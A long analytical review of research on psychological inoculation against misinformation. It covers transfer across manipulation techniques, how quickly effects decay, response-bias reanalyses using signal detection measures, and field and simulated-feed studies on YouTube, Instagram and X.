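People who had finished the game rated the false headlines in set A 0.25 points lower than people who had not yet played, but there was almost no difference for set B. The gap between ratings of true and false headlines widened slightly overall, from 2.06 to 2.18 points. It grew by about 0.16 points in set A and 0.10 in set B, where the increase came from higher ratings of the true headlines. A small real improvement could explain these numbers, but so might practice at rating headlines, which can't be ruled out without a control group.

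Dugas and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis with more favourable results for judgements of credibility. It found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of accurate information by 0.20. Researchers have long disputed whether technique-level lessons in particular have these effects, in a debate about response bias.

### Techniques that the lesson did not teach

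A harder test is whether a lesson on scapegoating helps people with a different technique. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested this on 19,735 people aged 45 and over in autumn 2024, in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026). Participants watched a video about scapegoating, decontextualisation (removing the context that gives a fact its meaning) or discrediting (attacking an opponent's character), while a control group watched highlights of the footballer Lionel Messi's career. The main videos lasted 50 seconds, and the researchers also tried 20-second versions in France, Germany and Italy.

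Viewers then rated posts using each of the three techniques and their neutral counterparts. One scapegoating post blamed teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, while its counterpart gave the share of Americans with a shopping addiction. The table shows how much each 50-second video widened the gap in how manipulative people found the two kinds of post. The figures for untaught techniques come from the supplement to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. An asterisk again marks a result that is not statistically significant.

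| Video | Scapegoating posts | Decontextualised posts | Discrediting posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 0.08 | 0.04* | 0.04* |
| Decontextualisation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Discrediting | 0.08 | 0.02* | 0.12 |

All the effects are small, but the video about decontextualisation helped about as much with the techniques it didn't cover as with the one it taught. If people were learning to recognise specific techniques, the figures on the diagonal should stand out, but they do so only weakly. The videos may instead have made people a little more attentive to manipulation in general. That would still be useful, since ratings of the matching neutral posts hardly changed.

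Participants also had to choose the technique that each post used from four answers, including "None of the above". Biddlestone and colleagues report effects of d = 0.14 to 0.38 on "technique discernment" for the technique in the video. These are the largest effects in the study, but the score is flawed. It subtracts the share of correct answers on neutral posts from the share of correct answers on manipulative ones, so it rises when people wrongly say that neutral posts use a technique.

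The 50-second scapegoating video raised the share of scapegoating posts that viewers labelled correctly by about 13 percentage points, but it lowered the share of neutral posts that they correctly marked "None of the above" by about 8 points. The score adds the 13 and the 8 to give an improvement of 21 points (d = 0.38). The extra false alarms on neutral posts should count against the viewers, which reduces the improvement to about 5 points.

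Every video, long or short, increased false alarms on the technique it taught. The list of answers may have encouraged this, because it always included the technique's name, even below neutral posts. For untaught techniques, the false alarms could cancel out the benefit. After the 50-second scapegoating video, people labelled more of the decontextualised posts correctly (d = 0.21), but their mistakes on the neutral counterparts rose by about the same amount (d = 0.23).

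The experiment shows that similar videos can have small effects in many countries, and among people older than the usual participants in such research. Viewers watched the videos and read the posts in their own language, so the experiment doesn't show that a lesson in one language helps with misinformation in another.

Including innocent examples in the training might reduce false alarms. Dugas and colleagues tried this in a WhatsApp experiment with 2,851 people in Jordan. One version of their game asked players to sort messages that used a misleading technique from messages that did not, while a shorter version showed only misleading messages. The fuller game clearly improved people's ability to tell headlines that used the techniques from headlines that didn't. The shorter game had a weaker effect, and infographics about similar techniques had no significant effect. Players of the fuller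 game also got more practice, so the innocent examples may not explain all of its advantage, but training without them gives people no chance to learn when not to raise the alarm.

### Facts against techniques

Most of these experiments compare a technique-level lesson with no lesson. To find out whether technique-level training works better than claim-level training, researchers have to give each kind to a different group and test both groups on the same material. Piltch-Loeb, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, did this with 1,991 unvaccinated American adults.

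The researchers made three 30-second videos. The factual one answered claims about vaccine injury with figures on how rare such injuries are. The rhetorical one described the tricks of anti-vaccine films, such as pictures of crying babies and unsettling sounds. The hybrid one combined the two. A control group learned to make a paper aeroplane instead. Everyone then watched an anti-vaccine video.

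| Average score after the anti-vaccine video | Control | Rhetorical | Factual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising rhetorical tactics | 3.67 | 3.98 | 4.10 | 4.14 |
| Willingness to share or support the video | 4.11 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Willingness to get vaccinated | 2.77 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

All three lessons did better than the control video, with no significant difference between them. The top row measures whether people noticed scary music, weird colours and vague language. Oddly, the factual video did at least as well on this measure as the one designed to teach people to spot such tricks. Piltch-Loeb and colleagues suggest that the scripts may have been too similar for viewers to tell apart in half a minute, or that hopeful music and friendly medical workers made all three persuasive in the same way. Another possibility is that the warning in all three lessons made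 people wary, and the rest of the content hardly mattered.

The comparison has two serious weaknesses. The researchers recruited each group through a separate survey instead of assigning people at random, and the groups differed in age and education, which the analysis could only partly correct for. The test also favoured the factual lesson, because both the lesson and the misinformation were about vaccines. Technique-level training is supposed to work better than a factual lesson on topics the lesson does not mention, and the experiment did not test any such topic.

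### How fast the effects fade

Nearly all these experiments tested people within minutes of the lesson. Banas and Rains found that resistance declined after about two weeks. In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments that followed 11,759 Americans for up to a month. Faunalytics, a research organisation for animal advocates, summarises the main results in *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*.

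The researchers tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the *Bad News* game and a video about emotionally manipulative language. The text's effect had weakened after about 30 days, and the evidence that any of it remained was inconclusive. The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. In the final experiment, people who had watched the video were still better than the control group at spotting manipulative posts 30 days later, and a 30-second version worked as well as one of nearly two minutes. In all three cases the effect dropped fastest in the first few days.

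The text trained people on specific claims, while the game and the video taught techniques. The effects of the game and the video lasted for very different lengths of time, so these results give no reason to think that either kind of training is generally more durable. The tests also differed. The video's test measured recognition of manipulative language, and people might remember what such language looks like for a month without being any better at judging whether a claim is true.

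Lewandowsky and Yesilada describe an earlier experiment in which the game's benefits lasted longer. The benefits wore off within two months, but lasted for three when the researchers tested players repeatedly in between. The tests presumably served as practice. Memory was also the best predictor of lasting resistance in the 2025 experiments, ahead of people's motivation to resist misinformation.

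A reminder after ten days generally helped, though its advantage was not significant for the text or the game. For the video, a reminder that repeated how to spot manipulation preserved the full original effect at 30 days. Showing the original video again or repeating only the warning about misinformation preserved about 86% of it. Up to 60% of participants had dropped out of one experiment by then, so the comparisons at 30 days are less certain than the initial effects.

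## Reanalyses of the human experiments: better judgement or more suspicion

The argument about response bias began with *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), which reanalysed ratings from five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. The original researchers had compared average ratings, whereas Modirrousta-Galian and Higham plotted receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, the curves whose area is the AUC. They concluded that the games made players more likely to call any news false without helping them tell true from false. They think this could do harm, since people who reject good evidence about vaccines may do more damage than people who believe that 5G masts cause COVID-19.

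### Before and after *Bad News*

Seabrooke and colleagues, including Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, later listed the effect sizes for the *Bad News* experiments. The table gives the main ones, in standard deviations. Each figure is the players' change from before the game to after it. A positive figure in the last column means they became more inclined to rate everything as false. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

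| Experiment | Participants | Discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey of players (2019) | about 14,200 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Trial against *Tetris* (2020) | 198 | 0.09* | 0.47 |
| Follow-up trial 1 (2021) | 118 | 0.12* | 1.40 |
| Follow-up trial 2 (2021) | 110 | 0.20* | 0.87 |
| Survey with two item sets (2021), set A | 480 in both sets | 0.16* | 0.39 |
| The same, set B | | 0.07* | 0.07* |
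| Real misleading posts (2022) | 1,216 | 0.02* | 0.37 |
| Plain false headlines (2022), set A | 968 in both sets | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| The same, set B | | 0.05* | −0.08* |
| Indian headlines (2023) | 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

(The 2020 trial collected ratings of true items as well as the 18 misleading posts, or nobody could have calculated its AUC.)

In the 2022 experiment with real misleading posts, the gap between average ratings of genuine and misleading posts widened, but the AUC hardly changed.

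Only three of the ten figures for discrimination are statistically significant. Seabrooke and colleagues discount the one from 2019 because the comparison was unfair. The researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had received so much coverage that players rated them close to the top of the scale before the game. But all ten are positive, so the game may have produced a small improvement that most of the experiments were too small to detect, although practice at rating headlines could have the same effect.

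Practice might also account for some of the extra suspicion. In the three trials with a *Tetris* group, those players also shifted towards "false", by 0.12, 0.55 and 0.20 standard deviations, but *Bad News* players shifted much further. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that the game could have caused such a shift by making all headlines, true and false, seem less credible, rather than by leading players to adopt a stricter standard.

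### The reply from inoculation researchers

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped participants tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical in general. The team, which included Lewandowsky and van der Linden, two leading proponents of inoculation, used a hierarchical Bayesian model. This kind of model estimates all the experiments together and treats their effects as variations around a common average, so small, noisy experiments have less influence on the result.

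In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as using misinformation with unrealistically obvious signs of falsehood, then 33 of them are not much stronger evidence than one.

Pooling could explain part of the disagreement about discrimination, since many small positive effects can add up to a clear one, but it does not explain the disagreement about bias. Most of the *Bad News* experiments in the table show a clear shift towards "false", while Simchon and colleagues find no such shift for games or videos. Comparing players with a control group instead of with their own earlier ratings would remove the effect of rating headlines twice, but in the *Tetris* trials it would still leave a difference of at least a third of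 a standard deviation.

### A second look at the Indian headlines

The largest improvement in the table comes from an Indian trial by Iyengar, Gupta and Priya (2023). It had no control group, and every participant saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after. The second set might have been easier to judge.

Seabrooke and colleagues therefore gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants in a preregistered study, and about half saw the two sets in reverse order. Each set contained six false headlines and two true ones. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The data were about ten times as likely under the hypothesis of no change as under the hypothesis of a change (a Bayes factor of about ten).

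For response bias they used a measure called B″D. If A is the share of true items that a person accepts as true, and B is the share of false items that the person accepts as true, then:

B″D = [(1 − A)(1 − B) − AB] / [(1 − A)(1 − B) + AB]

The measure of suspicion runs from −1, for someone who accepts everything, to +1, for someone who rejects everything. In the earlier example of a lesson that only shifted the criterion, it would rise from 0 to 0.49. Here it rose from 0.05 to 0.09, which was not significant. This experiment found neither better judgement nor a clear increase in suspicion.

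With 150 people, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −0.20 to 0.12 standard deviations, so an improvement as large as 0.45 looks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The order of the headlines does not explain the original finding either. If easier headlines had caused the improvement, the people who saw them in the original order should have improved too, and they did not.

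Seabrooke and colleagues also play down a Swedish classroom study by Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in which the average AUC of 516 pupils rose from 0.87 to 0.91. They give the effect size as d = 0.06, far below the usual threshold for a small effect. That figure must be wrong or on a different scale, because a rise of 0.04 would equal 0.06 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.67, which is impossible for a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The improvement was probably larger than they suggest, but the pupils rated the same items twice and there was no control group.

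They offer several reasons why the game might not improve discrimination. It spends little time on recognising true news, and reputable newspapers also use some of the techniques it teaches, such as polarisation. It teaches explicit rules, whereas people often judge headlines reasonably well by intuition. Practice with feedback might work better. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues (2024) with 2,558 people, players who did feedback exercises after *Bad News* improved their discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played the game did not improve. The feedback group also shifted less towards suspicion than the others (0.16 against 0.35). The gain in judgement is very small, but the results suggest that feedback can limit false alarms.

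### When a manipulative post counts as a false one

The two sides sometimes define a correct answer differently. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare true news with fake news. Simchon and colleagues refer to "reliable and unreliable news" and include videos. The same group's video experiments, such as those behind the YouTube campaign, mostly tested whether people could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, regardless of whether the posts were true.

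This difference can turn one result into another. Suppose a lesson makes people reject 15 percentage points more of whatever is manipulative, and changes nothing else:

| Item | Rejected before | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| False, manipulative | 60% | 75% |
| False, neutral | 60% | 60% |
| True, manipulative | 30% | 45% |
| True, neutral | 30% | 30% |

The value of d′ now depends on which items the researchers compare:

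| Comparison | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative items against neutral ones | 0 | 0.38 |
| Manipulative false items against neutral true ones | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| All false items against all true ones | 0.78 | 0.77 |

All three comparisons describe the same people after the same lesson. The first correctly shows that they have learned to spot manipulation. In the second, they seem to have become better at judging what is true, because every false item happens to be manipulative. In the third, they seem only to have become more suspicious, because they reject more true items as well as more false ones.

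For videos, then, the "better discrimination" that Simchon and colleagues found is probably better recognition of manipulation, at least in large part. Viewers may not have become any better at judging truth. The scoring problem explains less of the games' results. In most *Bad News* trials, the false items used techniques from the game and the true ones were ordinary news, as in the second comparison. This should have favoured the game, yet Modirrousta-Galian and Higham still found little improvement.

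### Emotional headlines, true and false

Researchers need all four kinds of item to settle how a technique lesson affects judgements of truth. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies that used them, with 7,286 people. The team based the headlines on real true and false content and wrote them with or without emotional manipulation. Lewandowsky was also on the team, so the results do not come only from critics of inoculation.

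A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, as in earlier experiments, but did not by itself help them tell true headlines from false ones. Neither did an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to think about whether content is accurate. People who received both did get better at telling true headlines from false ones, because they believed more of the true ones, whereas general suspicion would have made them believe fewer.

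In the interview *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook says the prompt helps by reminding people to think about accuracy. He says people care about truth, but when they decide what to share, they often think about whether a post is important or will make them look good. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, participants received the prompt before the video, so it may have led them to treat the lesson as help with judging accuracy instead of as a reason to reject emotional headlines.

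This explanation is plausible but incomplete. It comes from research on sharing, where people may not be thinking about truth at all. When an experiment asks people directly whether they believe a headline, the question should already make them think about truth, so it is less obvious why they need a separate prompt.

### What happens to belief in true information

The most favourable evidence on this point comes from *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the meta-analysis that Dugas and colleagues cite as evidence that inoculation lowers belief in misinformation and raises belief in accurate information. It covers 42 studies with 42,530 people, but only 12 measured discernment between real information and misinformation. In those 12, inoculation improved discernment by 0.20 standard deviations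 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.28).

Lu and colleagues used differences in average ratings, which can change without any change in judgement. They also combined lessons about specific claims with lessons about techniques. The lessons about claims raised credibility ratings more, and belief in real information rose most in studies of climate change. Many climate lessons tell people that scientists agree about global warming, which may explain why people then believe true statements about it more. In the studies of health misinformation, belief in real information did not rise significantly. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the game studies that both meta-analyses covered, Lu and colleagues also found mostly lower ratings of real news.

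*Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with even more participants (85,373), finds that inoculation lowers the credibility of misleading content by 0.35 standard deviations. It cannot help settle the dispute because it has no measure of belief in true content.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports a less favourable result, based on individual participants' answers from 30 experiments. In the main analysis, inoculation changed d′ by 0.002, with a 95% credible interval from −0.127 to 0.144. It moved the criterion towards "false" by 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212). Someone who had rejected 70% of false items and 30% of true ones would reject about 4 percentage points more of each. Paying people for correct answers raised d′ by about 0.20 without adding suspicion, so some of their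 mistakes seem to come from a lack of effort rather than skill.

The evidence for the inoculation estimate is weak, however. According to the supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had been inoculated. The researchers also excluded people who chose the midpoint of a rating scale, and in total more than a quarter of participants are missing from the data. According to the abstract, discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but in the supplement this seems to be a change in the control group. At four weeks, d′ had risen by 0.18 in that group. The change among inoculated people was 0.22 lower, so they had no gain.

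Stafford also cites a 2024 experiment as independent evidence that inoculation increases suspicion, although the experiment did not test inoculation. About 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw social media posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated three true and two false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these posts lowered belief in the true claims. The tips on spotting misinformation, which were the closest to a lesson on techniques, did not significantly lower belief in true claims in any of the three places, but they also did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Only the fact-checks improved that ability significantly, and only in the United States. A follow-up there found that all the effects on belief had disappeared within a week.

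*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People generally told true news from false quite well, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A lesson that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to make their more common mistake, doubting true news, even more often.

### An unfinished meta-analysis

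A larger reanalysis could help to resolve the disagreement. Its preregistration, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), sets out a plan to collect individual answers from many experiments, calculate d′ and c for each experiment, and pool the results. The researchers would score every item as true or false, so they would have to leave out the video experiments that only compare manipulative posts with neutral ones. In June 2025, Pfänder and Altay reported in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* that they had data from 13 experiments, none of them on inoculation, and that it was not yet clear whether interventions improve discrimination or only increase scepticism. They do not appear to have published final results since.

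## Field studies and simulated feeds on social media

In most laboratory experiments, people watch a video because a researcher pays them to, and minutes later they answer questions about what it taught. On social media they can skip the video, and nobody tells them when to use the lesson. Researchers who study prebunking on social media can test whether people recognise a technique when asked, whether they act on the lesson without a reminder, and whether they reject a falsehood they have not seen before. The YouTube and Instagram studies tested only the first. The X study and the most realistic simulated feeds tested the second. The best field evidence on the third comes from WhatsApp, text messages and classrooms, but much of it concerns other kinds of lesson.

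### One question on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of their videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements before other YouTube videos. Over 15 days the campaign reached about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched political or news content. Viewers could skip the advertisements, but 967,347 watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of those 967,347 viewers a single question, and 11,432 people answered, typically about 18 hours after the video. The control group was 11,200 similar users who answered a question without seeing either video.

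Each person read one headline and chose what it contained from four options, such as a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy or none of these. The researchers measured the difference between the groups with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers among treated users and controls. When both are near 50%, an h of 0.09 means a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. An asterisk in the table marks a result that is not statistically significant.

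| Video | Subject of the headline | h |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | An airline's heart-warming treatment of its passengers | 0.01* |
| Emotional language | A sick pensioner's terrible hospital care | 0.09 |
| Emotional language | A "horrific" TV show that inspires dangerous stunts | 0.08 |
| False dichotomy | Better schools or less crime | 0.21 |
| False dichotomy | Caffeine works for four hours or not at all | 0.06* |
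| False dichotomy | People are part of the solution or part of the problem | 0.13 |

The overall effect was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.12, so the size of the effect matters more than its falling just below that threshold. The videos produced roughly one extra correct answer for every 22 viewers. The same two videos had done far better in the laboratory, though on a different kind of test and immediately after viewing. The airline headline may have failed because the video on emotional language concentrates on anger and fear.

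Selection could explain part of even this small effect. The treated group included only people who had chosen to watch at least 30 seconds of a skippable advertisement about manipulation, about 18% of those who saw it. The controls were not selected this way, and people willing to watch such a video may already be better at questions about rhetoric. The question also had the weakness that Higham and colleagues pointed out. Every headline contained a technique, so a viewer who now saw emotional language everywhere would have scored well.

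### A larger gap on Instagram

van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, report a much larger difference. In February 2025 they showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34. It warned viewers about fearmongering and gave an invented headline as an example, "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer".

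Instagram's advertising tools do not allow random assignment, so the researchers used birth months. Users who gave April, July or October as their birth month formed the control group and did not get the video. This is a sensible substitute, since birth month should have almost nothing to do with spotting manipulation. (Some users don't declare one, but that affects both groups.)

After the video ran, the researchers questioned only the treated users who had watched at least half of it, who numbered 45,285, or 12% of those it reached. The controls did not have to show any such interest. This creates the same selection problem as on YouTube, and probably a worse one, because Instagram users can swipe past an advertisement at once. Of 472,612 plays, about 49,000 reached the halfway point and only 128 ran to the end.

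One to ten days later, both groups saw a headline and a poll with two answers, "fearmongering" and "false dilemma". In each group, 403 people answered. In the treated group, 59.6% correctly chose "fearmongering", compared with 38.2% of the controls (Cohen's h = 0.43).

Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the controls did worse than chance and the treated users scored only about ten points above it. Presumably something about the label "false dilemma" attracted people who had seen no video. Treated users could have answered correctly just by remembering that the video was about fear. With one headline and two answers, the poll cannot distinguish that from an understanding of emotional manipulation. It also could not measure false alarms, because its only headline was manipulative.

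Only 0.85% of the treated group and 0.34% of the control group responded, so respondents may not be representative of either group.

In July, five months later, the researchers polled both groups again. Of 244 treated users, 66.4% gave the right answer, compared with 44.0% of 432 controls, a gap of 22 points. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because a short message about one technique is easy to remember. That is possible, but in the laboratory the effects of prebunking lessons fall fastest in the first few days. The gap did not shrink at all in five months, which could also happen if people who watch half of such a video already differ from everyone else. The second poll probably reached different people from the first, and treated users were harder to recruit than before, so the most interested ones may have been over-represented.

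The same doubt applies to the study's only measure of behaviour. After the poll, treated users were about three times as likely as controls to click a link about the science of inoculation (0.31% against 0.11% of the times the poll appeared). But people who have already watched half a video on the subject are more likely to click such a link.

An analysis of everyone the researchers assigned to the video, whether or not they watched it, would avoid the selection problem and give a better estimate of what a campaign achieves. If the video really caused the full 21-point gain among the 12% who watched half of it, and had no effect on the rest, the average gain across everyone it reached would be about 2.6 points. The campaign was cheap, though, at $8.25 per thousand appearances of the advertisement. On YouTube, each view of at least 30 seconds cost about five cents.

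### Sharing on X

Neither of these studies recorded what people later read, believed or shared. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran campaigns on Twitter (now X) and tried to measure sharing there. Jigsaw, a Google unit that had helped make the YouTube videos, funded this study and the one on Instagram. Roozenbeek and van der Linden worked on all three studies.

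To reach people likely to come across misinformation, the researchers began with 4,963 users who had posted at least one tweet flagged on Birdwatch, the forerunner of Community Notes, and collected those users' recent followers. Removing likely bots and very small accounts left 967,640 accounts. The researchers ran a pilot in September 2021 and a larger campaign a year later. In each, about half of the targeted accounts were meant to see a 30-second version of the emotional-language video, and the rest a video about how children learn.

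What users shared did not improve. In each group of the pilot, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to sites that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. In the main campaign, the researchers used a language model to detect anger, fear and sadness in tweets and retweets, and found no meaningful change after the advertisements began. The few statistically significant hourly differences were in the opposite direction to the one intended, and with 576 comparisons, several would be expected by chance.

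The researchers also invited users from the pilot to take the test of manipulative and neutral posts that had worked in the laboratory. Treated users did no better than controls, but only 68 people gave valid answers.

This is very weak evidence that the video has no effect on sharing, because hardly any of the targeted users saw it. To protect privacy, the platform showed advertisements to only about 30% of the accounts on an uploaded list, filled the rest of the audience with similar users it chose itself, and did not reveal which users were from the list. The advertisements appeared about 246,000 times, or once for every four accounts on the lists. Combining this rate with the 30% figure, Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that at most 7.5% of the targeted users saw a video. Even that seems high, since an advertisement can appear on a screen without anyone watching it. The platform counted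 only about 141,000 video views, which would lower the share to about 4%.

Suppose the video made everyone who saw it post 10% fewer unreliable links. With 7.5% of the group exposed, the group's total would fall by 0.75%, which in the pilot means about 290 links out of 39,000. Two identical groups could easily differ by that much. The researchers themselves attribute the result to failed delivery and do not claim to have shown that the video has no effect. (They had planned another study, but in February 2023 the rest of their advertising money vanished from their account.)

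They also used their noisy data to show how easily a field study can produce a false success if researchers choose the statistical method and time window afterwards. When they compared the groups over the whole period, most of the emotions they tracked differed significantly. When they narrowed the window to a day or two around the launch, some differences remained but made no sense as effects of the video. When they narrowed it to within an hour of the launch, almost none remained. A second statistical method suggested that the treated group had retweeted slightly more anger and sadness, whereas the first had suggested the opposite.

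Roozenbeek and colleagues would expect a small effect even with perfect delivery. The video can change what someone shares only if that person is inclined to share bad content, does so by mistake and not out of habit or political loyalty, is willing to watch the video, takes in the lesson, and then meets such content before the lesson fades. If half of all users met each of these five conditions, about 3% would meet them all, and half is surely too high for some of them. Research they cite suggests that very few people share misinformation by mistake.

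One intervention, a quiz about spotting online trolls, reportedly had a substantial effect. People who took it retweeted less for a week, but they retweeted less of everything. This makes it hard to tell better judgement from general suspicion, a problem that also arises with ratings.

### Prompted and spontaneous recognition

A viewer who answers a question about a headline is showing prompted recognition: the question says that there may be a technique to find, and often names it. Recognition is spontaneous when people notice the technique with nobody asking. Someone who can pick "false dichotomy" from a list of four might still scroll past the choice between pine-needle tea and the drug companies without a second thought, or share it. (Language models can have a comparable gap, in that they distrust a message and then act on it anyway.)

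Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested spontaneous recognition with the full-length video on emotional language. Participants were told to browse as they usually would on Yourfeed, a mock platform where people can scroll through posts and like or share them. Partway down the feed, they saw a video they could not skip, either the one on emotional language or an unrelated one about bananas, freezer burn or curling. The researchers recorded what participants liked and shared and how long each post stayed on the screen, without asking them whether anything was manipulative.

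The four experiments with the video differed mainly in what the feed contained:

| Experiment | Participants | Posts in the feed | Effect on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | 953 | Real tweets | None found |
| Study 3 | 962 | Real tweets, shorter feed | None found |
| Study 4 | 951 | Invented posts with five manipulation techniques, and neutral posts | None found |
| Study 5 | 966 | Invented posts with emotional manipulation only, and neutral posts | Less sharing (d = 0.16) |

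The invented posts came from the laboratory tests of the YouTube videos. Under the conditions closest to those tests, the video reduced sharing nearly as much as in the laboratory, where the effect was 0.21. The effect disappeared when the feed also included posts with scapegoating, personal attacks and other techniques. In Study 4, the data favoured no effect on sharing by about fifty to one. The video had no reliable effect on likes in any experiment, and the results for viewing time were inconsistent.

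The experiments with real tweets are weaker evidence against inoculation than they might seem. Wang and colleagues chose the tweets with software that measures positive and negative sentiment, but a tweet can be very emotional without being manipulative. Even a viewer who had learned the lesson perfectly would have no reason to stop sharing a friend's happy news. Unchanged sharing could therefore mean either that viewers failed to apply the lesson or that they correctly saw little manipulation in the tweets.

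Study 4 is harder to explain away, because its posts were clear examples of the technique. Wang and colleagues think the unrelated posts distracted people, or that a run of clear examples straight after the video helps people consolidate what they learned. Participants in Study 5 may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the video makes that fairly obvious whatever the feed contains. The Study 5 feed was shorter too, with 27 posts after the video instead of 60, so the mixture of techniques may not be the only reason for the difference.

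These conditions were more favourable than real life because the video ran in full, usually with the sound on, and people saw the posts immediately afterwards. A lesson that people do not apply in those conditions is unlikely to work better in a real feed the next day. But the experiments measured engagement, not belief, so they would not have detected a change in belief alone. Some participants may have noticed the manipulation and believed the post less without changing what they shared.

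Forecasts of prebunking's effects also depend on whether people who recognise a technique share less. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models Italian political and news debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 to estimate what prebunking would do across a whole platform. The paper takes its effect size from the YouTube research and, to convert it into fewer retweets, has to assume that better recognition reduces sharing in proportion and that the effect lasts a month. The X study could not test the first assumption, and Study 4 counts against it.

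Even under these assumptions, prebunking only modestly reduced retweeting and left the separation between political audiences almost unchanged. Switching users to a chronological feed made audiences less separate, with a similar drop in retweets. The model includes which politicians and outlets people retweet but not whether a post is true, so it cannot show whether prebunking would mainly reduce retweets of false posts.

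### Real false posts, one at a time

An earlier simulation used real misinformation and had more encouraging results. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 30 posts about health, politics and money to 2,430 people in Britain. Fifteen were false and had been collected by fact-checkers, including a video that recommended putting hydrogen peroxide on the skin to treat cancer and an invented quotation in which Donald Trump praised Karl Marx. The other 15 were legitimate posts with similar topics and formats.

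One group received what the researchers call an inoculation, which warned them about misinformation and gave them a checklist: who posted this, do they have relevant expertise, is there any evidence, how old is it, and are there spelling mistakes or odd-looking logos? They then chose the three checks that mattered most to them. A second group saw warning labels, similar to Facebook's, on 9 of the 15 false posts. A control group received neither the inoculation nor the labels.

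The table shows the change in each group compared with the controls. The bottom row gives changes in odds, which are close to changes in frequency because people rarely shared anything. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Behaviour | Checklist, false posts | Checklist, legitimate posts | Labels, false posts | Labels, legitimate posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Like" or "love" | −50.5% | −15.0% | −25.0% | No significant change |
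| Any reaction | −42.0% | −20.8% | −20.7% | No significant change |
| Sharing (odds) | −56% | About −49% | −37%* | No significant change |

The checklist halved positive reactions to false posts, but it also made people less willing to engage with legitimate ones. McPhedran and colleagues take the larger drop for false posts as a sign of somewhat better judgement. That seems right for likes, although if people had only become more reluctant to like any post, likes for false posts would also have fallen by a larger proportion because they are rarer. If people normally liked 5% of false posts and 20% of legitimate ones (hypothetical rates), a general reluctance that halved the first figure would cut the second by about 38%, whereas likes for legitimate posts actually fell by 15%.

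The evidence is much weaker for sharing, the outcome that matters most to someone worried about what spreads on social media. The odds of sharing fell by about half for both kinds of post, and the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference between them, so people seem to have become more cautious about sharing in general.

The labels had a smaller effect on false posts and did no detectable harm to legitimate ones. This is an advantage of working claim by claim, because a warning appears only where a fact-checker has found something wrong. But the researchers chose to label 60% of the false posts, and on a real platform the share could be far lower, especially for new rumours.

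The checklist also protected against some posts more than others. Its effect on reactions differed significantly from the average for 10 of the 15 false posts, above it for some and below it for others. These 10 were four of the five political posts, four of the five financial posts and two of the five health posts. The effect of the labels did not vary significantly between posts. Some variation in the checklist's effect is to be expected, since a checklist that mentions poor spelling and strange logos gives little help with a neatly presented fake quotation.

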